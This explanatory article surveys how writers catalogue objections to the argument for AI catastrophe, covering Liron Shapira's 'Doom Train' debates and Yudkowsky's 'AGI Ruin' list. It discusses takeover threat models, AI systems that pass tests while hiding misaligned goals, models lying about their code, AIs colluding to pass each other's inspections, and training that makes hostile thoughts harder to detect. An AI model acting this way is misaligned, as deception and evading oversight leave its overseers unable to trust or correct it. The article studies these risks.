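# Catalogues of stopping points in the argument for AI catastrophe, and how they are organized

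## The argument being catalogued and what a stopping point is

The argument for AI catastrophe is that people are on course to build artificial intelligence more capable than themselves, that they will probably fail to control it, and that it will then kill them or take away their control over their future. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Many people think the argument is wrong, but they disagree about which step fails. Some doubt that machines will ever become smarter than people, while others expect the machines to be harmless or governments to intervene. Several writers have therefore tried to catalogue every point at which a person might reject the argument, or every reason not to reject it. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, the podcaster Liron Shapira describes his catalogue as a "Doom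 Train" with stops where people get off.

The argument has no official wording. In plain form it has five steps:

1. People build AI that goes far beyond human ability.
2. That AI could overpower humanity if it tried.
3. Its goals conflict with human survival.
4. People fail to correct it or to stop it.
5. Catastrophe follows.

The first step uses two terms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people at all significant mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far beyond the most capable people. Those who expect ASI to come soon after AGI see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. *The Problem*, a statement of the case by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants work towards ASI halted, notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It adds that the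 program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. AI that can do AI research would also speed up its own improvement.

For the second step, MIRI compares an ASI, as a lower bound, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Overpowering humanity may take less than that. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for people choosing a career, also considers a vast number of copies of one roughly human-level system acting together, and different systems colluding.

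The third step explains why such a system might have goals that harm people. It relies on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, much as drivers bound for different distant cities all need fuel. Neither thesis shows that an AI will have a bad goal, so the argument adds that developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals in, and that training can instil goals the developers didn't intend. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an AI trained to win a simple racing game. It had always seen a shiny coin along the way, and when the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI veered after it and sometimes lost.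 Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or people in general, want.

People can prevent the fourth step by refusing to build the dangerous system, or by detecting and disabling it once it exists. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) doubt that either safeguard will last. A ban has to hold worldwide even though each party stands to gain by continuing development, and monitoring has to be nearly perfect for thousands of years because small risks accumulate.

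The fifth step depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and people differ over that. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI holds political control but lets people run their private lives. A person's P(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, so a stricter definition of doom lowers the figure. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction specifically at upward of 90% if there is no aggressive policy response soon.

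Other writers divide the same argument differently. Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. 80,000 Hours has five claims, but the last is about whether work on the problem is neglected and tractable, which has no bearing on whether the catastrophe happens. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith opened a well-known 2022 version with one premise about AI systems that have several properties at once. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits that premise into separate claims about capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness (an AI's knowledge of what it is and whether it is still in training). MIRI and 80,000 Hours both discuss the AI's goals before its power to win, the reverse of the list above. The conclusion requires both, so their order doesn't affect the logic. These differences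 are a reason not to read too much into the number of steps or their order.

### What makes a claim a stop

A stopping point, or stop, is a claim that, if true, would let a person reject the conclusion that AI will cause catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues give four examples, which they call survival stories, any one of which is enough. Either scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans AI research, powerful AI arrives with goals that give it no reason to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

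Whether a claim counts as a stopping point can depend on the period being considered. Some critics say that scaling up language models will never produce AGI and that developers will need a new kind of design. That may well be a stopping point for someone asking about the next twenty years, but Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years and treat it as little more than a delay.

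A premise is part of the argument, and a stop is usually a claim that some premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating any premise in a related argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung produces a survival story. But one premise can yield more than one stop. Their own first premise fails if the science stalls or if governments forbid the research, and these count as two stops. This is one reason a catalogue can be much longer than the argument it covers.

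Objections are a wider class than stopping points. An objection is any reason to think worse of the argument, and it may show only that a premise lacks support. "All of this is speculative" is a common objection, but it doesn't describe a course of events in which people survive. Cappelen and colleagues organize their paper around survival partly because they want sceptics to say how humanity survives, and they think the answers will also be speculative. A sceptic can fairly reply that one can doubt a claim that lacks evidence without offering an alternative account. That reply lowers confidence in the argument but is not a stopping point. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise allows that some of the gaps she lists may be filled convincingly.

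A difficulty is an obstacle to human survival, and it is pessimists who collect these, whereas sceptics collect objections. MIRI argues, for instance, that tests in settings where an AI has no real chance of taking over reveal little about what it would do if it had one. If a reader finds this unconvincing, or someone invents a better test, that removes one obstacle but leaves the rest. Denying a difficulty therefore amounts to a stop only when no other obstacle remains.

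The last term, crux, is relative to the person judging the argument. Aryeh Englander's *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (2024) defines a crux as a claim that meets two conditions. Your estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI must shift by at least 5% depending on whether the claim is true, and you must give at least a 5% probability both to its being true and to its being false.

A little arithmetic separates cruxes from stops. If a stop would rule out catastrophe altogether, then

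P(doom) = P(the stop is false) × P(doom, given that the stop is false).

Someone might give a stop a 20% chance of being true and put the chance of extinction at 50% if it is false. Their P(doom), meaning the probability of extinction, is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Learning that the stop is true would lower that to zero, and learning that it is false would raise it to 50%, so the stop is a crux for them. It is not a crux for someone who gives it a 1% chance, because they are already too sure it is false. It is also not a crux for someone who is nearly certain of another stop and would put extinction at 2% even if this one were false.

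Some cruxes are not stopping points. Englander's examples include the year human-level AGI arrives. A late date might halve someone's estimate of the risk, but no date refutes the argument. The definition of a crux also covers claims that change the estimate only in combination, which a list of single entries can easily miss.

### How two stops can be related

Two stopping points can bear on each other in quite different ways, but in a list they all look like separate items to accept or reject.

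One stopping point may presuppose that another has failed. Some people hope that an ASI would keep humans around to trade with, on the economic principle that even a party better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the principle fails when the stronger party has more to gain by overpowering the weaker, and that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. This hope matters only if an ASI exists, so a reader who thinks the science will stall first never reaches the question. A list is in dependence order if each entry arises only after a reader has answered the earlier ones in a particular way.

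Two stops may also lie on different branches, so that no single course of events raises both and neither can serve as a fallback for the other. If one developer pulls far ahead of the rest, an optimist could say that it will take the years it needs to make its system safe, because it has no close rival. The hope might be different if many powerful systems develop side by side: misaligned systems could lock one another in a stable conflict that leaves none free to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues classify this possibility as an extreme case of oversight.

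Two entries in a catalogue overlap when the same event would make both true, so that it is counted twice. Suppose AI research slows because funding dries up and researchers come to disapprove of the work. In a catalogue that lists both "the science will stall" and "society will hold back", this slowdown would make both entries true. Cappelen and colleagues raise this case and let the reader decide whether to classify it as a scientific barrier or as a choice by society to hold back.

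The fourth relation holds between separate claims that tend to be true together. If researchers learned to read an AI's inner workings, they could check that its goals were right and also catch systems whose goals were wrong. Alignment and oversight could each succeed without the other, but this advance would help both. They can also fail for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues first call the challenges to their survival stories structurally independent, but later grant that a conflict of interests that makes AI hard to align also makes it hard to oversee. Someone who learns that alignment has failed should therefore think oversight less likely to succeed.

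### Why one stop can be enough, and why it sometimes is not

The five steps form a conjunctive argument, so it fails if any one of them is false. An AI could be far more capable than people, able to defeat them, and set on a goal that would kill them, but there would be no catastrophe if its operators noticed in time and switched it off. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a standard picture from accident prevention, in which harm gets through a stack of Swiss cheese slices only where every slice has a hole.

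A disjunctive argument has several separate routes to its conclusion, so blocking one leaves the others. For example, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering can quickly outperform people, and lists advantages that would each be enough: speed, mathematical ability, gains from added hardware, and skill at making hardware work better. Proving that added hardware will stop helping would block only one of these routes. The opposite claim, that AI will reach human scientific ability and stay near it long enough for society to adjust, is conjunctive because it requires every one of those advantages to fall short.

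Real versions of the case for catastrophe mix the two forms, which makes stops harder to list. Overpowering humanity is one of the five steps, but there are several ways to do it. "Superintelligence is impossible" defeats a version of the argument that relies on superintelligence, but not the version in which millions of human-level systems run much of the economy and the weapons, which Cappelen and colleagues describe as a separate route to destruction. The five steps are themselves only one route to extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes AI that pursues goals of its own from accidents and misuse, such as AI helping someone to create a lethal pathogen. Being convinced that alignment is easy gives someone a good reason to reject the five-step argument, but no reason to dismiss the pathogen risk.

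The MIRI researcher Nate Soares had argued that AI doom is disjunctive, because survival requires many things to go right and any of them could go wrong. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* replies that any event can be written as a conjunction or as a disjunction, and that its likelihood depends on the probabilities of the parts. For example, ten independent conditions with a 99% chance each will all hold about 90% of the time, so a long list of requirements does not by itself make survival unlikely.

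The same post sets out four conditions for a single AGI project to cause doom: the AI must be the kind of agent that misalignment would give a motive to take over, alignment must fail, the AI must get access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to win. The author's offhand guesses are 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and they multiply to 5.25%. Across all the AGI projects that people will ever run, however, one failure is enough, so a stopping point must hold for every project, and the author's estimate rises to about 25%. If projects were independent and equally risky, five or six would be enough to reach that level. The author expects a great many projects, but with closely correlated outcomes and a risk that falls as developers learn.

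Catalogues organize the stopping points in five ways. Some, like the Doom Train, set them along a single line. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" numbers the difficulties without putting them in a strict order. Others classify sceptics by where they leave the argument. A fourth kind collects answers to common questions and lists of cruxes. A fifth ties each objection to a premise, as Grace does, or to a branch of a probability tree. These approaches differ in whether the order of the stops reflects how they depend on each other, whether the stops' probabilities can be multiplied together, and whether the lists include the reasons people actually reject the argument.

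## One line of stops: the Doom Train

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast on which he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will probably wipe out humanity, usually against a guest who disagrees. The guests have included an economist, a chemist, several software engineers and a Nobel laureate, and their reasons for disagreeing have little in common. Shapira uses the Doom Train to find out which reason a particular guest has. He describes it in *Doom Debates* as the series of claims and arguments that lead to a high P(doom), here meaning the probability of doom from ASI. Anyone with a low P(doom) must reject something in the series, so he asks guests where they get off and then tries to talk them back on.

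The metaphor goes back at least to October 2024, when Shapira promised in his notes to an episode of *Doom Debates* to take the guest, the podcaster Keith Duggar, past orthogonality, instrumental convergence and other "popular stations" on the train. He put "doom train" in quotation marks and credited nobody for it. An interview he gave to another channel that December has a chapter called "The Train of Apocalypse". The stations in the Duggar episode were topics and premises from the argument for catastrophe, but by June 2025 Shapira was using each stop to represent a reason to reject the argument.

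### The 83 stops and the 11 claims

The longest version is an episode from 7 June 2025 in which Shapira goes through 83 stops in 28 minutes, or about 20 seconds each. He groups them under broader claims. He spends more than six minutes on doubts about whether AGI will come soon and whether AI can go far beyond people, and little more than a minute on each of the next three claims.

Two days later he released a recording from Manifest, a forecasting conference, where he had tried a shorter list on the audience. It has 11 claims:

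1. "AGI isn't coming soon." The list gives no date. When a challenger asked for one a year later, Shapira (2026) chose ten years, and added that he would still call 2050 pretty soon.
2. "Artificial intelligence can't go far beyond human intelligence." Someone can accept AGI and still leave here.
3. "AI won't be a physical threat." This is the view that software can't hurt anyone, or that people could simply switch it off.
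4. "Intelligence yields moral goodness." To get off here is to reject the orthogonality thesis, at least for the systems people are likely to build.
5. "We have a safe AI development process." If a system started to get out of control, someone would spot it and shut it down.
6. "AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace." Developers would then have time to notice trouble and respond.
7. "AI won't try to conquer the universe." It might have no goals of its own, or modest ones.
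8. "Superalignment is a tractable problem." Superalignment means aligning AI that is far more capable than the people doing the aligning.
9. "Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace." Not everyone who accepts the previous claim accepts this one. Roko Mijic, a guest in March 2025, thinks alignment is easy but still sees a high near-term risk, because he expects chaos and fighting over superintelligence.
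10. "Unaligned ASI will spare us." It might want to trade with people, for example, or to study them.
11. "AI doomerism is bad epistemology." This is a complaint about how pessimists reason, and it makes no prediction about AI.

The first six claims are also the first six chapter headings of the 83-stop episode, in the same order.

Shapira calls the train a series and promises to show "the whole track", but he doesn't explain the order of the stops. Most of the list roughly follows a story in which AI arrives, surpasses people and becomes able to hurt them, and then either its character or its makers' precautions prevent the worst. The final claim doesn't fit that story. A person who distrusts all long-range forecasts could get off at that stop before hearing any of the others.

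### Inside two of the headings

Several quite different arguments can fall under a single heading, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", which helps explain why the list needs 83 stops. Devin Elliot, a software engineer who appeared on *Doom Debates* in December 2025, thinks that language models are reaching their limits and depend on the software wrapped around them to look intelligent. He puts truly intelligent machines a thousand years away. Shapira expects superintelligence within a decade and replies that the models already show reasoning without that software.

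At a live debate in June 2026, a challenger called Igor accepted that AI was improving but argued that it might run out of electricity. He said developers use exponentially more power to train each advance, and a vastly superhuman system might need more than the Earth can supply. Shapira answered that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so intelligence can't inherently need that much, and that engineers have already beaten nature's efficiency elsewhere, since solar panels capture more of the sun's energy than leaves do. Igor then asked how soon AI would become that efficient, and guessed that it wouldn't happen before 2032. Shapira considered 2032 soon, so after three minutes they barely disagreed.

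Another challenger, Federico, thought that warnings like Shapira's would lead researchers to put more work into safety, which would slow them down. Shapira replied that this assumes people will act sanely, and that frontier researchers' behavior already shows they don't. Federico's argument is about timing, so it belongs under this heading, but it would fit just as well under "we have a safe AI development process". It doesn't depend on an engineer's view of language models. A host who hears only "AGI isn't coming soon" therefore doesn't yet know which argument to answer.

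"Intelligence yields moral goodness" is a philosophical stop that Shapira notes comes up often on the show. The economist Scott Sumner, who debated him in 2025, finds the idea plausible, as did Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), Robins defends it with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Less intelligent animals seem to follow their immediate interests, and early human societies cared mainly about family and tribe, but people later arrived at principles that apply to everyone. A much greater intelligence might continue in the same direction, especially if it understood what suffering is like.

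Shapira asks how a brain made of atoms could make contact with moral facts. In his view, evolution explains human morality without them, because people gain from cooperating with others who cooperate. His counterexample is the highly intelligent psychopath. A few people can do well in a trusting society by exploiting everyone else, so psychopaths persist in small numbers, and intelligence doesn't make them moral. He argues that an ASI would have even less reason to behave well, since a human psychopath still needs other people's help. Robins wasn't sure that this explained enough. If exploitation worked so well, he would expect many more psychopaths than there are.

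Their exchange brought out two claims under this heading, that a superintelligence cannot be evil and that it could be evil but people are unlikely to build one that is. Robins readily gave up the first, since he could imagine an arbitrarily intelligent psychopath. He kept some hope for the second because he estimated that more than 95% of the smartest people are decent. Shapira's evolutionary argument is aimed at this hope. If people are decent because their ancestors depended on one another, the proportion of decent people is weak evidence about machines with a different history.

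Peter Clark, who challenged Shapira at the 2026 debate, made the case without moral realism. He argued that adults don't go around stamping on ants, that people have given up hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of logging to protect the spotted owl, and that an ASI would value the species that created it even more. Shapira granted that an AI might set aside a habitat for humanity, but doubted that it would last, because AIs that reserve resources for others would lose ground to AIs that use everything to copy themselves. His answer shifts from what intelligence does to a mind's values to competition between AIs, which the heading doesn't mention.

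### Three claims at LessOnline

Clark and Igor were taking part in a session at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, on 6 June 2026. For this event Shapira reduced the train to three claims and stated them from his own side:

- "Godlike ASI is coming soon."
- "We won't align the first ASIs."
- Even if people do align them, the resulting balance of power will be lethal.

Challengers now had to attack one of his premises instead of picking an exit. Each claim was debated for 15 minutes. People queued to face him one at a time, and when half the audience raised their flags, a producer called up the next person. The shorter list also needed looser terms. He used "godlike" to mean something as astonishing to us as the civilization of 2046 would be to a person from the year zero. One participant objected that future humans wouldn't really be gods.

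On the second claim, Shapira compared an AI in testing to a student who has found ways to cheat. He argued that developers mostly judge a system by its outputs, so one that has learned to pass their tests will look aligned until it is free to do something else. A challenger called Ishan thought this assumed what it needed to prove. He said a neural network starts out blank, so training doesn't have to suppress an existing wish to kill people. When a present-day model lies about the code it has written, he argued, developers have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, and the model isn't hiding a goal. Shapira didn't answer this directly. He said he wanted to take a broader view, and described self-replicating superintelligence as a state the world tends towards, as the early Earth tended towards life. Ishan replied that we have evidence for life but none yet for this.

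Slava, the next in line, expected advanced AI to look like a company, with many agents exchanging messages that weaker systems could read and check. Shapira accepted this for an organization that people had designed, but worried about a system that begins to copy itself like a computer virus and learns that being easy to read is a disadvantage. They didn't resolve their disagreement, but they had narrowed it from whether alignment is possible to whether AI would keep an inspectable structure once it had a reason to lose it.

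The third claim met a different kind of objection, because the challengers rejected the situation it describes. Shapira imagined many rival powers, each with an ASI that does what its owner wants, in an arms race much less stable than the nuclear one. William pointed out that a few laboratories were then at least a month ahead of the rest. He argued that the first aligned ASI could use that time to stop dangerous competitors from appearing, so there would never be many rivals. Ishan returned to argue that advanced AI needs giant data centres, and that no laboratory would give terrorists the secret of self-improvement. Marius, who spoke last, complained that Shapira was assuming a world that made his case easier.

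Shapira then stated the missing premise, that there would be at least five such powers and perhaps 5,000. He explained that he had included the claim in case he was wrong about alignment. Marius asked whether one laboratory was more likely to pull ahead and win. Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way, though he had already conceded to William that things would look good if a single aligned ASI took off quickly. The question he left undecided matters to anyone who thinks alignment will succeed, but in the 11 claims it is only implicit in "once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace".

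### Riding the line with a guest

Shapira had met Robins at the Manifest session, and in July 2025 he interviewed him on the show about all 11 claims. He asked Robins for a probability at each stop, but warned that the stops aren't independent enough to multiply the probabilities properly. They covered the first three claims in less than a minute, because Robins thought AGI was probably close and saw almost no hope in the other two. Robins gave "intelligence yields moral goodness" a 30% chance and Shapira gave it 2%, and they spent ten minutes on it.

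By the end of those ten minutes Robins conceded that someone could argue him down to 20% or even 15%, but he would first want to hear from a person who really believed the claim. Shapira praised this as a rare change of mind, though it was closer to an offer to reconsider. Robins had made a firmer change before the interview. Three weeks earlier he had given a 40% chance to AI being aligned with human interests by default, but he lowered that to 15% after reading a paper from the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents.

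Robins and Shapira also divided the later stops differently. Robins saw no real difference between a safe development process and a manageable pace, so he gave both the same answer. He split "AI won't try to conquer the universe" into three possibilities: the AI has no goals of its own, it has goals that happen to match ours, or it has other goals but doesn't want to expand. Shapira would have put the matching goals under superalignment. Robins wanted to keep them separate, because hoping that an AI turns out well without much effort is different from hoping that researchers manage to fix it. They sorted this out in a minute or two, but a listener comparing two guests' answers to the same stop might not realize that the guests had answered different questions.

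Robins's answers to the 11 claims implied a P(doom) of 38%, but he had begun the episode at about 3%. He gave three reasons for the difference: earlier predictions of doom had failed, forecasters with strong records expected humanity to be fine, and people inside the AI companies and government seemed unworried. None of these is about AI's abilities or goals. He and Shapira discussed them for half an hour, longer than they had spent on the whole train, and when Robins revised the weight he gave them, his P(doom) rose to 8%. The nearest stop, "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", is too vague for a host to know which of these reasons to discuss.

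Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher with his own formal theory of intelligence, posed a different problem in December 2025. His P(doom) is tiny because he thinks that limited resources will constrain a superintelligence and that it will tend to cooperate. The limit on resources fits best under "artificial intelligence can't go far beyond human intelligence". Cooperation could go under moral goodness, under "AI won't try to conquer the universe", or even under "unaligned ASI will spare us". Shapira first discussed Bennett's theory and instrumental convergence with him, and didn't ask where he got off the train until 84 minutes in. They then spent 20 minutes on their main disagreements. When a guest has his own theory, the list is more useful for translating it into familiar terms than for finding out what it is.

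Some guests worry about a different harm from AI. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, argued in March 2026 that AI threatens people's jobs and not their lives, according to Shapira's notes announcing the *Doom Debates* episode. That position alone doesn't identify which of the 11 claims explains why everyone would survive.

The online commentator Destiny rode the Doom Train early in 2026. His ride was much shorter, and Shapira came close to asking him only whether AI could destroy humanity and whether it would. In about 11 minutes, Shapira asked whether AI could vastly surpass human intelligence and whether it could doom us, and then whether intelligence guarantees morality. He labelled the next part of the conversation "the vibes-based case against doom". No stop on the list has that name, but a general feeling that things will work out may be a common reason for a low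 P(doom), and asking about specific claims is a good way to discover that someone has no more specific reason.

### The case for a single line

The best argument for the Doom Train is that it makes vague disagreement specific. "I'm not that worried" is hard to debate, but someone who has to choose between "it isn't coming soon" and "it will be kind to us" commits to a claim that evidence or argument could count against. They also give up some other replies, at least for the moment. A guest who has agreed that ASI is near and could overpower humanity can't easily cite chatbots' mistakes as a reason not to worry.

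The list of stops also saves time. Robins and Shapira agreed on three large questions in under a minute, which left them time for the one they disagreed on. Without a list, two people can easily spend an hour on a point that neither thinks is decisive. Because the stops are fixed, regular listeners can also notice where guests tend to get off, as with the recurring question of intelligence and morality.

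A line also suits podcasts, because someone listening while driving can't look at a diagram but can remember which stop the conversation has reached. Shapira doesn't believe that the real considerations form a line. He suspects that an AI able to model the question properly would use 11,000 stops joined in a dense graph, and he compares this to how brains reason, through huge numbers of connections that nobody could summarize. Listeners couldn't follow such a graph, but the 11 claims make the subject simple enough to talk through in an hour. Their order matters less for this purpose than having a next question ready.

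The train has a weaker record at changing people's minds. In July 2025 Shapira titled part of a joint episode with another podcast "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)". Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became another exception that December, when he admitted he hadn't considered Shapira's counterarguments before. A guest who doesn't change their mind may still have told the audience exactly what the disagreement is about, which is a large part of the format's purpose.

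Believers can also be asked to name their stop. About 37 minutes into their conversation, Destiny asked Shapira where he gets off, and they discussed it for almost nine minutes. The question was fair because Shapira puts the probability of doom by 2040 at 50%, so he gives even odds that something on his own list, even if only a delay, will keep humanity alive until then.

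## Numbered difficulties in no strict order: "AGI Ruin"

Every stop on the Doom Train is a reason to think people will survive. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an earlier catalogue that co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compiled in 2022, instead gives his 43 numbered reasons why hopes of surviving AGI fail. A reader who wants stops from it has to work out which hope Yudkowsky was trying to refute in each entry.

Yudkowsky makes three preliminary remarks before the list, numbered −3 to −1. In the first, he takes the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence for granted and refers doubters to a different introduction. He then sets a low standard for alignment, saying he would accept a powerful AGI that can carry out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Finally, he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build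 an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that they are not on course to work out its contents in time.

These remarks address some common objections in advance. "Nobody needs perfect alignment" doesn't work against Yudkowsky's argument, because he doesn't ask for perfection. "Intelligence yields moral goodness", a stop on the Doom Train, has no entry in "AGI Ruin".

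### What the sections cover

Section A (items 1–9) covers why people have to solve the problem and how hard a version of it they face. Yudkowsky argues that AI won't stop at the human level, and that a sufficiently capable system could overpower people with little more than an internet connection. An unaligned system at that level would kill everyone, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try". They can't just decline to build AGI either. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

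The leading group must therefore use its AGI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and only wants to indicate how powerful the system would have to be.

Section B (items 10–36) covers the technical difficulties, in four parts:

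- B.1 (10–15) is about the leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Developers can train a system only where its mistakes are survivable, and must then rely on that training where they aren't.
- B.2 (16–24) is about goals. Training a system towards a target doesn't put that target inside it. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, and they invented contraception.
- B.3 (25–33) is about reading an AI's thoughts and checking its plans.
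- B.4 (34–36) collects other schemes, such as confining an AI or having AIs check each other. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspecting the designs of one that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any inspector that lets its designs through.

Section C (items 37–43) is about the people involved. Yudkowsky argues that most safety researchers choose problems where they can appear to succeed, that nobody has a workable plan, and that it is a bad sign that he had to write the list himself.

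The three sections follow a rough order, though the order within each is much looser. Yudkowsky opens Section B with an imagined optimist who thinks training works like a genie granting wishes, and Section C with one who points to all the progress in AI safety.

### Turning a difficulty into a stop

Four items from different parts of the list show how to recover the hope behind an entry:

- **Item 5:** A developer can't solve the problem by building only weak AI, because someone else will build a stronger system. The stop is "People can get everything they need from AI that is too weak to be dangerous."
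- **Item 13:** Many alignment problems won't appear until systems are already dangerous. The stop is "Trouble will show up early, in systems weak enough to fix."
- **Item 27:** Training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. The stop is "Researchers will read an AI's mind and train the dangerous parts out."
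- **Item 40:** Geniuses from fields with quick, clear feedback may be no good at a problem without it. The stop is "Once the danger is obvious, money and brilliant people will solve it."

Each of these stops requires more than denying its item. If item 27 is false, and an AI trained against a detector never learns to hide anything, that helps only if researchers have a good detector. In item 25, Yudkowsky argues that they have no idea what is going on inside these systems. In item 26, he adds that catching a medium-strength system planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that won't, and that a less careful rival may go ahead anyway. Anyone who hopes to stop the argument by reading an AI's mind has to answer all three objections, so the list contains fewer stops than its 43 entries suggest.

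A reader can also accept an item on the list and still stop short of its conclusion. In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated every item for *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and they concluded that they should have scored the two separately. One of them mostly agreed with item 26, for example, but saw a reason for hope, because they thought that catching an existing prototype trying to kill people would transform the debate in governments and laboratories.

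### Which items carry the argument

One way to find the most important items is to delete each in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows. Without item 3, the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, developers could recover from a failure and try again. Yudkowsky says that practically all the real lethality comes from this item. Without item 2 the AI couldn't win, and without item 4 people could wait until they were ready. Item 10 matters nearly as much, since an alignment method that carried over reliably from safe conditions to dangerous ones would probably work on the first critical try. Items 16 to 19 give reasons why the AI's goals would be wrong to begin with.

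No single item is enough to make the case for catastrophe. Having only one chance is not very dangerous if the task is easy, and a system that could defeat humanity might have no motive to do so. Together, these items make up most of the five-step argument.

Item 35 matters to the argument only if somebody proposes to have AIs check each other. Items 5, 32, 36 and 40 also each rule out a particular escape, such as training AI only to imitate human writing (item 32). In *On AGI Ruin*, an item-by-item reply to the list, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that some entries exist only to answer a particular excuse. He reduced the list to ten claims, one of which, that most safety ideas are known not to work, covers dozens of Yudkowsky's details. He was least convinced that five other groups would catch up with the leader within two years, because the leader might have a skill or an insight that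 others couldn't quickly copy.

Some entries overlap: in items 7, 11 and 30, Yudkowsky denies in different ways that a pivotal act could be both sufficient and safe. A few entries in section C have little to do with AI. In item 39, he says he worked all this out without anyone arguing him into it, and doesn't know how to teach others to do it. This is relevant to how many people might solve the problem, but most of the DeepMind group thought a researcher could make progress without having come up with all the arguments alone.

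### Does the problem have a natural order?

Yudkowsky says he tried several times to write a well-organized version and failed. People have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, each wants to see a different key point first, and some get loudly upset when they don't. He published what he calls "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing.

That explains well why no order pleased everyone, but it doesn't show that the arguments have no logical order. Someone who expects people to unplug a dangerous AI will want item 2 first, and someone who trusts training will want item 16 first. These preferences reflect what each reader doubts, not which claims depend on which.

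Some items depend on others. One DeepMind respondent agreed with item 5 "assuming #4", since weak AI might be enough if the world could agree to build nothing stronger. Others accepted items 8 and 9, about the dangers of more capable systems, only if item 5 was true. Mowshowitz wished that Yudkowsky had mapped such dependencies, and would probably have moved the discussion of the pivotal act earlier because he kept needing to refer to it. But many items could go almost anywhere in the list. For example, item 16, on how training shapes goals, does not depend on item 34, on how superintelligences would cooperate.

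Claims like these can be put in many sensible orders. Yudkowsky repeatedly failed to find a good one, as one would expect if several orders followed the logic but none suited every reader. He had not shown that a good order was impossible, and the book he co-wrote in 2025 has one.

### Three later arrangements

*Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, the first attempt to reorganize the list, appeared the same year (2022). Its author found the original longer and less organized than they would have liked, and rearranged it in four parts: why people need to solve alignment, why it is hard, the available techniques, and the state of the field. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave ten reasons in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He had been citing Yudkowsky's list to explain his own worries, but thought it emphasized open technical problems over the basics. The third arrangement is *If Anyone Builds It,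 Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Subject | *AGI Ruin* | 2022 summary | Bensinger | 2025 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can go far beyond people | Item 1 | Part 1 | Point 1 | Chapter 1 |
| AI could defeat humanity | Item 2 | Part 1 | No separate point | Chapter 6 |
| Why an AI would have a motive to kill people | Assumed | In passing | Point 2 | Chapter 5 |
| Training doesn't instil the intended goals | Items 16–19 | Part 2 | Point 3 | Chapter 4 |
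| Reading an AI's thoughts | Items 25–33 | Part 3 | Points 9 and 10 | Chapter 11 |
| People aren't on track to solve the problem | Items 37–43 | Part 4 | Points 6 and 8 | Chapters 11 and 12 |

The summary stays closest to the original. Its author moved the point about the first critical try from the opening section to the start of the reasons why alignment is hard, next to the shortage of time. The points about confining an AI and playing AIs off against each other also moved there, from the miscellaneous schemes. The pivotal act now comes at the end of the opening part, after the arguments that make it seem necessary. One reader wanted that passage removed entirely, as wildly inappropriate for technology executives and military leaders. The author kept it because it was central to Yudkowsky's case, but removed the example of burning GPUs.

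Bensinger made a larger change by arguing for what Yudkowsky had assumed. In his second point, he asks the reader to imagine a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing a way to run a human brain at high speed on a computer. He argues that most such plans work better if they include seizing resources and removing threats, so carrying one out would very probably kill everyone. The danger is in the plan, so an AI doesn't need to be self-aware or hate people to be dangerous. His next two points are that current methods produce systems more like random plans than like human planners, because the systems lack the complicated machinery that makes people behave as they do.

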